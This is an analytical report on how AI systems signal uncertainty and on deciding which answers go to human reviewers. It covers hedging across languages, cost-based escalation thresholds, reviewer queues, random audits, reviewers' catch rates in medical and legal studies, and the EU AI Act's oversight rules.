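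The display for each step comes closest of the three to stating a reason for doubt. It showed the main claim with the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. People who saw it were less confident in their final answers, yet they clicked 43% fewer links and ran 28% fewer web searches than people who saw no uncertainty. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking elsewhere, and one explained that the tool had already summarised the key information.

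Each display needed its own method of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the method. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because real models are often overconfident when wrong. A percentage that tracked accuracy better might have helped more.

Other experiments also give little reason to expect much from the format alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's judgment with its confidence did worse than unassisted raters on the cases the model got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two candidate answers, which raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify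 Truthfulness* (2023), people who read explanations arguing both sides of a claim were less confident in their wrong judgments than people who read retrieved passages, but they were also less confident in their correct ones.

### The same hedge in another language

All of these experiments used English, and hedges do not mean the same thing in every language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how models word their confidence and how readers react. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 exam questions in five languages, with example answers that prompted the models to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". People rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and software trained on those ratings labelled the Llama answers.

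Across five languages, an average of 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong: 11% in English, 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin. The averages for the two Llama models were 39% and 49%. In German, the larger Llama model's strongly worded answers were right about 34% of the time, almost the same as its accuracy on all questions, so strong wording was not a useful sign that an answer was right.

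How often a model uses strong wording also matters. GPT-4o used it in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones. Out of 1,000 answers in each language, about 47 in English and 144 in Mandarin would therefore be both strongly worded and wrong. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak. These differences match how people use the languages. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers, while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty.

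To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 fluent speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all also fluent in English. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. For each question, they saw only the opening words of a model's answer and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up.

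| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded answers expected to be wrong and trusted | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row multiplies the two rows above it. By this estimate, readers of Japanese are about 1.6 times as likely as readers of English to trust a strongly worded answer that is wrong.

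Readers treated weak and moderate expressions of certainty in French and German much as they did in English. But Japanese speakers relied more on answers in Japanese than in English at every level of expressed certainty, including hedged answers. "I think" is a weaker warning in a language where it is a routine courtesy, so GPT-4o's extra hedging in Japanese protects readers less than its frequency suggests.

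The strongest evidence here is the comparison of the same people in two languages. The English figure in the table averages all three groups, so the differences in that row partly reflect who took part. The estimate also combines errors on exam questions with reliance on geography questions, and assumes that readers trust wrong answers as often as right ones. Participants saw only the opening words, so nothing in the answer itself could make them suspicious. Even so, a company that translates its English hedges for Japan should test them on Japanese readers before relying on them.

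### Hedging, refusing or asking

Microsoft's design guidance cites a 2024 experiment to support its recommendation of first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". In that experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an AI system that was right half the time. They could also search the web. When the system hedged in the first person on half of its answers, agreement with it fell from 81% to 75%, and the share of correct final answers rose from 64% to 73%. An impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…", had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People with no AI system got 74% of answers right, at least as good a result as any other group's.

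The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful in general. When an answer was wrong but had no hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers were still right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw no hedges at all. General caution helps when half the answers are wrong, but in a home segment where 95% are right, it would prevent few errors and could lead people to reject good answers.

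Users who doubt a model's answer also need another way to check it, which web search provided here. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, participants had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

The medical experiment had no refusals, but the group without AI gives a rough idea of how people would manage after one. Where the system was wrong, 52% of people who saw a first-person hedge answered correctly, compared with 65% of those without AI. Where it was right, the figures were 89% and 78%. If a share $p$ of the hedged answers is right, hedging gives better results than refusing when

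$$0.89p + 0.52(1-p) > 0.78p + 0.65(1-p),$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 0.54. By this estimate, a company should withhold an answer that is more likely wrong than right and show a likelier one with a hedge. The break-even point is only approximate, because it comes from exploratory results on eight questions. It would be lower in a segment where customers can't easily find the answer themselves.

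The commercial objection to hedging is that customers will find the product useless and leave. The same experiment offers some support for this. First-person hedges lowered people's stated willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant called the system "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not lower willingness, but they also did less to prevent errors. Stated willingness is weak evidence about whether customers would leave, and none of these experiments followed people who could switch to a rival product. Microsoft warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's own users.

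When a model is unsure about something the customer knows, a question is more useful than a hedge. The customer can answer "Are you asking about Canada or the United States?" in a few words, which removes the cause of the error, whereas "I'm not sure" leaves them to guess what is in doubt. Models rarely ask such questions unprompted. In replays of the puzzle exchanges with images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on instructions for which the original model had chosen the wrong piece (22%) as on those for which it had chosen correctly (11%).

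## Deciding which answers go to a human reviewer

A clarifying question only helps when the customer knows the missing fact. If the doubt concerns the law itself, the company needs a person who knows the law, and that person's time is expensive. In a new segment, a model that stays too confident can give wrong answers that aren't sent to reviewers. Random checks of accepted answers help catch these. If the model's confidence falls instead, reviewers can receive more answers than they can handle, and the company may need more reviewers or a slower launch.

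### The escalation rule

The threshold for review again follows from costs. Let $c$ be the cost of a review and $w$ the cost of a wrong answer that reaches a customer. Releasing an answer that is correct with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)w$, so review is cheaper when $p < 1 - c/w$. If a review costs 5 dollars and an error costs 50, it is cheaper to review any answer that is less than 90% likely to be correct.

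If a review costs 5 dollars and a wrong answer costs 50, the system should release an answer without review only when it is at least 90% likely to be correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost when confidence is calibrated, and that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If stated confidence is ten percentage points too high, the system releases answers that are only 80% likely to be correct. Releasing an answer that is 85% likely to be correct saves the 5-dollar review but has an expected cost of 7.50 dollars. To restore the intended standard, the company would have to accept only answers with a stated confidence of 100%.

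A very small change in confidence can also send every answer to review. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) applies the same rule with a review that costs a tenth as much as an error, so the rule accepts an answer automatically only if its confidence is at least 0.9. On mathematics problems, an adjustment lowered a Qwen model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers accepted automatically fell from 73.0% to zero.

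### Reviewers who miss errors

Real reviewers miss some errors. Let $r$ be the catch rate, and assume that reviewers never spoil a correct answer. The extension below is simple arithmetic, not a result from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's paper. A reviewed answer now costs $c + (1-p)(1-r)w$, because some errors still reach the customer. This is less than $(1-p)w$ when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{rw}.$$

If the costs stay the same but reviewers catch only half of the errors, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. Weaker reviewers should get fewer answers because each review costs the same but prevents fewer errors. If reviewers caught 10% of errors or less, no review would save more than it costs. The threshold would fall further if reviewers sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones.

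In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) derive a rule of similar form from a model of busy reviewers. A reviewer should check a draft when its risk of error, multiplied by the reviewer's skill and the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of reviewer time.

The lower threshold makes the best use of weak reviewers, but total costs are still higher than with better reviewers. An answer that is 70% likely to be correct costs 15 dollars on average without review, 5 dollars with a perfect reviewer and 12.50 dollars with one who catches half the errors.

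### When the model decides for itself

Some companies let the model choose when to involve a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

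In most runs, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that type of case. For example, it might include the fact that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rate across cases with different accuracies. The accuracy at which the line crosses 50% is the model's *implicit threshold*. The last column applies the escalation rule in reverse to find how bad an error would have to be to justify that threshold.

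| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. The prompts stated no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with the smaller GPT-5-nano would change its escalation policy considerably without intending to.

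To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the accuracy figure and measured how often the model escalated cases. They then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without the figure and when the figure is 85%, its inferred estimate is 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). The method is indirect, and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose, so the same rate could correspond to several accuracies.

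GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But its estimates for individual types of case ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. A company that relied on the average would pay for unnecessary reviews in one product and miss errors in another.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right and escalate otherwise. The table shows how often the models followed this rule.

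| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Costs stated | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| More reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen only when it also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini always does some reasoning, which may explain why the cost statement alone helped it. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so small differences are weak evidence.

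The researchers got even better results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure in the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on films, which were not in its training. Without the accuracy figure, its score dropped to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalating. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. A company entering a new segment also lacks that figure, and training the model to apply the rule does not provide it.

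### When reviewers run out of time

The escalation rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, but each answer sent to a busy team also delays the answers behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula for the average wait before work on a task begins:

$$\text{wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+v^2}{2} \times m,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time that the team is busy, $m$ is the average review time and $v$ is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. The formula treats the team as a single reviewer and assumes that answers arrive at random.

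Suppose a team can review ten answers an hour, at six minutes each, with $v = 1$. The home segment sends it six an hour. A new segment then adds 20 queries an hour, of which the model answers six incorrectly. The wait depends on how many of the new answers fall below the confidence threshold:

| New answers below the threshold | Total reviews per hour | Time the team is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
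| Before the launch | 6 | 60% | 9 minutes |
| 5% | 7 | 70% | 14 minutes |
| 10% | 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 15% | 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 20% | 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

In the last row, the queue never stops growing, and even then the team sees at most four of the six wrong answers. Reviewing all six would bring the load to at least 12 an hour, so no threshold can solve the problem with this team. Wang and Rachev (2026) reach the same conclusion with a more general model in *Operating Imperfect AI*. In their model, when demand and unreliability are too high together, no escalation policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly.

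In the 5% row, the team can keep up with the review queue before complaints are counted, but at least five wrong answers an hour reach customers because the model is too confident in them. If all five lead to complaints that take six minutes each, the team has 12 jobs an hour, which is more than it can handle.

A shortage of labelled examples can send too many answers to reviewers too, because a company with few of them has to set a cautious threshold. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the median share of answers escalated was 32% with 96 labels and 13% with 384. The escalated answers went to GPT-6 instead of a person, but at those rates a human team would have 190 more answers to review per 1,000 with the smaller set of labels.

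*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) adds a penalty for waiting to the escalation rule. In the main tests, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. Without the waiting penalty, answers below 75% confidence would go to review. The expected delay lowers that threshold to at most 69%, even when the queue is empty, and it falls further as the queue grows. This keeps the total penalty down, but customers who arrive at busy times are less likely to have their answers reviewed.

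Wang and Rachev find that when the model becomes less reliable, the system should escalate more answers and let the review queue grow for a while. Higher demand calls for the opposite adjustment. A launch in a new segment may well increase demand and reduce reliability at the same time, so the two adjustments would conflict.

Overloaded reviewers may also choose to check less. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, when risky drafts become more common, the error risk at which a reviewer checks a draft rises from about 11% to 33%. These numbers come from a model of rational reviewers, not from observations of real ones. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets reviewers' accuracy vary with their accumulated workload and limits how much work they receive.

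*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping reviewers' total hours, for example at 100 a week. The cap applies to the time they actually spend, because estimates could be too low. It protects the quality of each review, but the company still has to decide whether to delay any answers left unreviewed, withhold them or release them with a warning.

### Confidence gates and random audits

A confidence gate, which sends the least confident answers to reviewers, usually finds more errors than sending the same number of answers at random. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this on roughly 6,100 questions about company filings, with reviewers able to check 20% of the answers. Random selection would send them 20% of Qwen3-8B's errors. Ranking answers by the model's own true-or-false assessment raised this to 37%, and ranking them with a classifier that reads the model's internal state raised it to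 45%.

Even the best method missed more than half of the errors. About 19% of all answers were wrong even though eight repeated samples agreed with them. When Wang moved the classifier between two sets of financial questions, its AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16, so its advantage could shrink in a new market segment.

If a confidence gate alone decides which answers get reviewed, nobody learns whether the accepted answers were right, so overconfidence can continue unnoticed. Saketos and colleagues tested this on medical exam questions, using agreement among 20 samples as the confidence signal. When all 20 agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as their best learning method. That policy did much better on mathematics, where agreement was more informative. Their learning methods start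 with a pessimistic estimate of accuracy at each level of confidence and revise it as reviews come in, so a new segment needs many reviews at the start.

Random audits are a simpler way to find confident errors. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), reviewers check every answer below a confidence threshold and a random share of those above it. The threshold rises when they find an error above it and falls slightly when they find one below it. If they audit 5% of the answers above the threshold and the target is to leave 10% of errors unreviewed, each rise is 170 times as large as each fall, partly because each error found in the audit represents about 20 errors above the threshold.

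Over time, the share of errors that go unreviewed approaches the target, however poor the confidence scores are. Random audits alone would have to cover 90% of answers to meet that target. In tests on screening harmful requests, coding interviews and labelling data, the combined methods needed substantially fewer reviews.

The guarantee is weak at first. With a 5% audit rate and a threshold step size of 0.1, the expected escape rate could be 30 percentage points off target after 100 model errors, but only three points off after 1,000. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that auditors are always right. If auditors missed half of the errors they saw, about 55% of all errors would reach customers instead of 10%.

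In the 5% row of the queue example, 19 new answers an hour go unreviewed, and about a quarter of them are wrong. Auditing one of these an hour would reveal at least one error on about 91% of eight-hour days, but it would raise the average wait from 14 to 24 minutes.

An audit can also include some answers from every level of confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) divides answers into confidence bands and samples from each. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) gives a small real example using data from clinical trial documents. Reviewers upheld 87% of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and all 24 items chosen at random from the rest. The random sample is reassuring, but with only 24 items, the true error rate among the rest could still be as high as about 12%.

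### Reviewing whole segments, topics or high-stakes answers

A company can review every answer in a new segment instead of relying on the model's confidence. There appear to be no published comparisons of this policy with a confidence gate, but the escalation rule supports it when accuracy is low and confidence is uninformative. If 70% of answers are correct, releasing them all without review costs an average of 15 dollars per answer, while reviewing them all costs 5 dollars per answer if reviewers catch and correct every error.

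In the queue example, the team can review only ten answers an hour, and reviewing all 20 new answers each hour would bring its load to 26. The company could instead start with three new queries an hour, which would keep the team 90% busy. After 100 working hours, the company would have 300 labelled answers to help set a threshold for the segment.

Topic rules, such as the Australian hardware chain's referral of all electrical questions to a tradesperson, also work regardless of the model's confidence, but they hold back correct answers along with wrong ones.

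Rules based on stakes fit the escalation formula because $w$ can differ between answers. With a 5-dollar review, the threshold is 50% for an answer whose error would cost 10 dollars and 99% for one whose error would cost 500. There is little evidence that this helps in practice. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a simulation in which considering impact and other factors cut high-impact errors from 11.9 to 2.5 per 1,000 decisions, with the same share automated. But the decisions were synthetic, and the simulation's assumptions determined how useful those other factors would be.

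It also matters whether a reviewer can do anything about the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) ranks answers by the chance of an error, its impact, the cost of a review and whether a review is likely to help. With a 20% review budget, this ranking did about as well as one based on risk alone on one measure of wrong-answer exposure. It did better on another measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers can act on.

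### Who bears the cost across languages

When several languages share one review budget, the language in which the model is most confident tends to get the fewest reviews. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* measured this with queries in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The system ranked all queries together by confidence and escalated the lowest half from a small model to a larger one, not to a person.

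Across nine combinations of task and model family, the gap between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points. On average, the system escalated 44% of English queries and 51% to 53% of queries in each other language. Under the shared ranking, English accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 62.5% when every language had an equal quota. The other languages each gained 0.3 to 0.6 points from sharing a ranking. However, Bangla had the fewest escalations in three of the nine combinations, and Urdu in one.

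Equal quotas had little effect on overall accuracy, with no statistically clear difference in seven of the nine combinations. They also did not consistently narrow the accuracy gap between languages. On difficult reasoning questions, confidence was barely better than chance at identifying errors that the larger model could correct, so selection was poor under both policies.

Customers whose answers go to a human reviewer also have to wait. With the English threshold from the 14-language study by Du and colleagues, Tamil speakers would wait more often than English speakers and still receive more errors. Reviewing Tamil answers only as often as English ones would reduce the waiting but let even more wrong answers through.

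## How many errors human reviewers catch

Every escalation rule depends on reviewers catching errors. In two experiments whose published counts allow the calculation, people who saw a model's wrong answer ended up with the right one only a little over a third of the time. Some countermeasures help, but few have good evidence behind them. Reviewers seem to help most when they have knowledge the model lacks, so a new market segment needs reviewers who know it.

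### Where a review goes wrong

A reviewer of the draft answer to the Canadian's tax question checks doubtful points against memory or a source. Reviewers check less when a draft looks plausible, and a fluent account of the American rule looks plausible to anyone who doesn't know the Canadian one.

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. Confirmation bias can make it worse, because a reviewer who already believes the draft tends to notice evidence that supports it and discount the rest. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the 2025 paper *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, found that automation bias increases with mental workload, so a long queue of drafts probably makes it worse too.

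Some errors are much harder to spot than others. A reviewer can catch an invented court case with a quick search. But in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender said that a legal research tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence may give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case that doesn't support it. A reviewer would have to read the case to notice the error.

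The model's confidence may not help the reviewer either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law. Meta AI often applied rules that an amendment had replaced, while its stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10. A reviewer who learned the law before the amendment could easily approve the mistake.

### Trials with wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

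The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages include the three cases with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice averaged about 62% on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done by themselves.

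*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied CORA, a retrieval system that shows the passages behind its answers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each question, they saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

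The counts behind that improvement look less reassuring when split by whether CORA was right:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 | 48 |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 | 31 |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians gave the right final answer 34% of the time, down from 52% before they saw its answer. Citations seem to have contributed to the drop. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did.

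Those groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control how convincing the sources were. Physicians may also have been less confident on questions where a wrong answer looked well supported. Still, this is a serious problem for retrieval grounding, because it can supply convincing sources from the wrong country.

People without expert knowledge did about as badly. In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people recruited online questioned an older OpenAI model before answering a set of four questions with two options each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had recorded the model's answers beforehand, and one answer in each set was wrong.

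Participants got 72 of those 192 questions right, or 38%, compared with about half expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Participants worked out the answer in only 40 of the 192 cases, about one in five, by questioning the model and finding contradictions.

Experts can do much better when they can examine the evidence directly. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed tissue images with help from an image model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 observations in which a pathologist did harm by adopting an error. By contrast, a reviewer of a tax answer may see only the draft and a few retrieved passages.

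### Review compared with the model alone

Reviewers can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, five percentage points more than the physicians who had seen its answers. The physicians corrected 31 of its errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right.

The earlier escalation formula did not count correct answers that reviewers changed to wrong ones. Here reviewers caught 34% of wrong answers but lost 10% of correct ones. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if fewer than about 76% of the model's answers are correct, so it could help in a difficult new segment and do harm in the home segment. The reviewers were physicians who had committed to their own answers first, and people who only approve or reject a draft might lose fewer correct answers.

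The wider literature shows a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Their 2024 analysis, mostly of other kinds of AI, found that the combination was 0.64 better than people alone and 0.23 worse than the better of the two.

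AI agents searched for the new papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples. Just 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and results varied widely. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard for a company entering a new segment, because it may not yet know which is better there.

Medical trials offer some support. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone.

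In an exploratory analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This suggests that review could be divided in the same way. A reviewer could check only whether a rule applies in the customer's province and tax year, while software checks that the cited passage matches the draft.

### Changing how reviewers work

A reviewer who answers before seeing the draft has something to compare it with. The physicians who used CORA did this, but still gave up 17 of 48 right answers after seeing wrong advice. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Answering first also means the reviewer has to do the work that the draft was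 supposed to save.

Requiring reviewers to open the source helps when they can tell that it doesn't support the answer. In the CORA study, three physicians rated the citations for 192 questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Withholding the answers without that support would have stopped about 13 of the 24 wrong answers, but also 25 correct ones.

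That check took three physicians per question. The researchers estimated that each physician needed roughly two minutes or less to answer, rate the sources and decide whether to change their answer. Software had already highlighted the relevant sentences, so finding and reading a tax guide would take longer.

Giving reviewers more time to search is not enough on its own. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 freelancers each checked a model's answers to 48 hard questions, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. The model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74%, or 73% when the model also gave them a list of suggested research questions. Ten people working without AI were right on 73%.

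After searching, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They may have found support for one of its claims and taken that as support for its conclusion. At 20 minutes per question, a reviewer can check three answers an hour, compared with ten in the earlier queue example. The researchers paid $17.50 per question, which is expensive given that participants did no better than the model.

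In the first study, participants who saw arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. Their confidence was also less well calibrated. The study did not separately report the extra time needed to read two arguments.

Warnings about the specific case have better evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval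 1.4 to 13.9).

The warning should take only seconds to read, but producing it requires running three more models. It could fail in a new segment if all three lack the same information about that segment. The benchmark figure could also make reviewers too confident if the model is less accurate there than on the benchmark.

### Feedback, planted errors and second readers

Reviewers who never learn what they missed have little chance to improve. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers.

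When people saw the AI's explanations and then learned the right answer, they did 0.30 standard deviations better than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. When they saw explanations but got no feedback, they did 0.31 worse than that same baseline. The 0.30 estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no benefit. None of the studies tested feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

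Feedback takes little of the reviewer's time, but someone has to establish the right answer. In a new segment, that may require an outside expert. Without one, tax errors might surface only months later, when the reviewer has forgotten the case.

Planting known errors in the queue is a practical way to measure the catch rate and give reviewers immediate feedback, though none of these studies tests whether it makes reviewers better. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. At six minutes each, checking all 100 takes ten hours. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a correctly stated American rule in a Canadian answer, because obvious mistakes would make the catch rate look too high. Software must also stop planted errors from reaching customers.

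A second reader doubles the review time. If each reader independently catches 34% of errors, together they catch 56%. The real improvement is probably smaller because both readers may miss the same convincing errors, especially if neither knows the segment. The second reader should work without seeing the first one's verdict, which could bias their review.

### Queues full of one kind of case

A confidence gate can send reviewers an unusual mix of cases, which may affect their judgement. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of deciding which chest X-rays a person should read. Images of the rarer class made up about 3% of the training set. When the software handled 90% of all images itself, it sent people 38% to 48% of the rare ones. Queries from a new segment could similarly make up a disproportionate share of a review queue.

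The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, 62% when 90% were, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. People who keep giving the same answer may start to doubt it because they expect more variety. Exploratory results fit that explanation. After long runs of the same answer, participants who saw mostly one type of image were more likely to be wrong when they switched.

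Studies of airport security and breast-cancer screening have found the opposite problem, that people miss rare targets. If 90% of the drafts in a queue are correct, those studies suggest reviewers will miss errors, while the galaxy result suggests they will change correct drafts. The galaxy participants were not experts and saw no AI advice, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger in a review team. Telling reviewers what mix of correct and incorrect drafts to expect might help, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest.

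Smaller queues might reduce fatigue, but this experiment does not directly support them, since accuracy did not fall over the 150 images. However, sorting pictures for one session is very different from checking legal answers all day. Capping the queue does not make each review longer, but answers beyond the cap have to wait longer.

### Reviews that failed in practice

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that courts have dealt with more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer did the research, and his colleague signed the filing without reading the decisions it cited.

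In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California case, a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief, and lawyers at a second firm used the outline in the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two cited decisions didn't exist. The special master, a court-appointed official, wrote that the citations had initially persuaded or at least intrigued him. He discovered the problem when he looked them up, and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

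In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. The report cited research that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government had already published the report when an outside academic found the errors.

In all three cases, opening the cited source would have exposed the mistake. Subtler errors, such as citing a real judgment that doesn't support the claim, are less likely to become public, so the known cases probably understate how many errors reviewers miss.

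### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. An ordinary customer-service assistant would probably fall outside this category. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias.

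For remote biometric identification, the EU AI Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not set a number of reviewers or a minimum share of errors they must catch.

Changes to the Act in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

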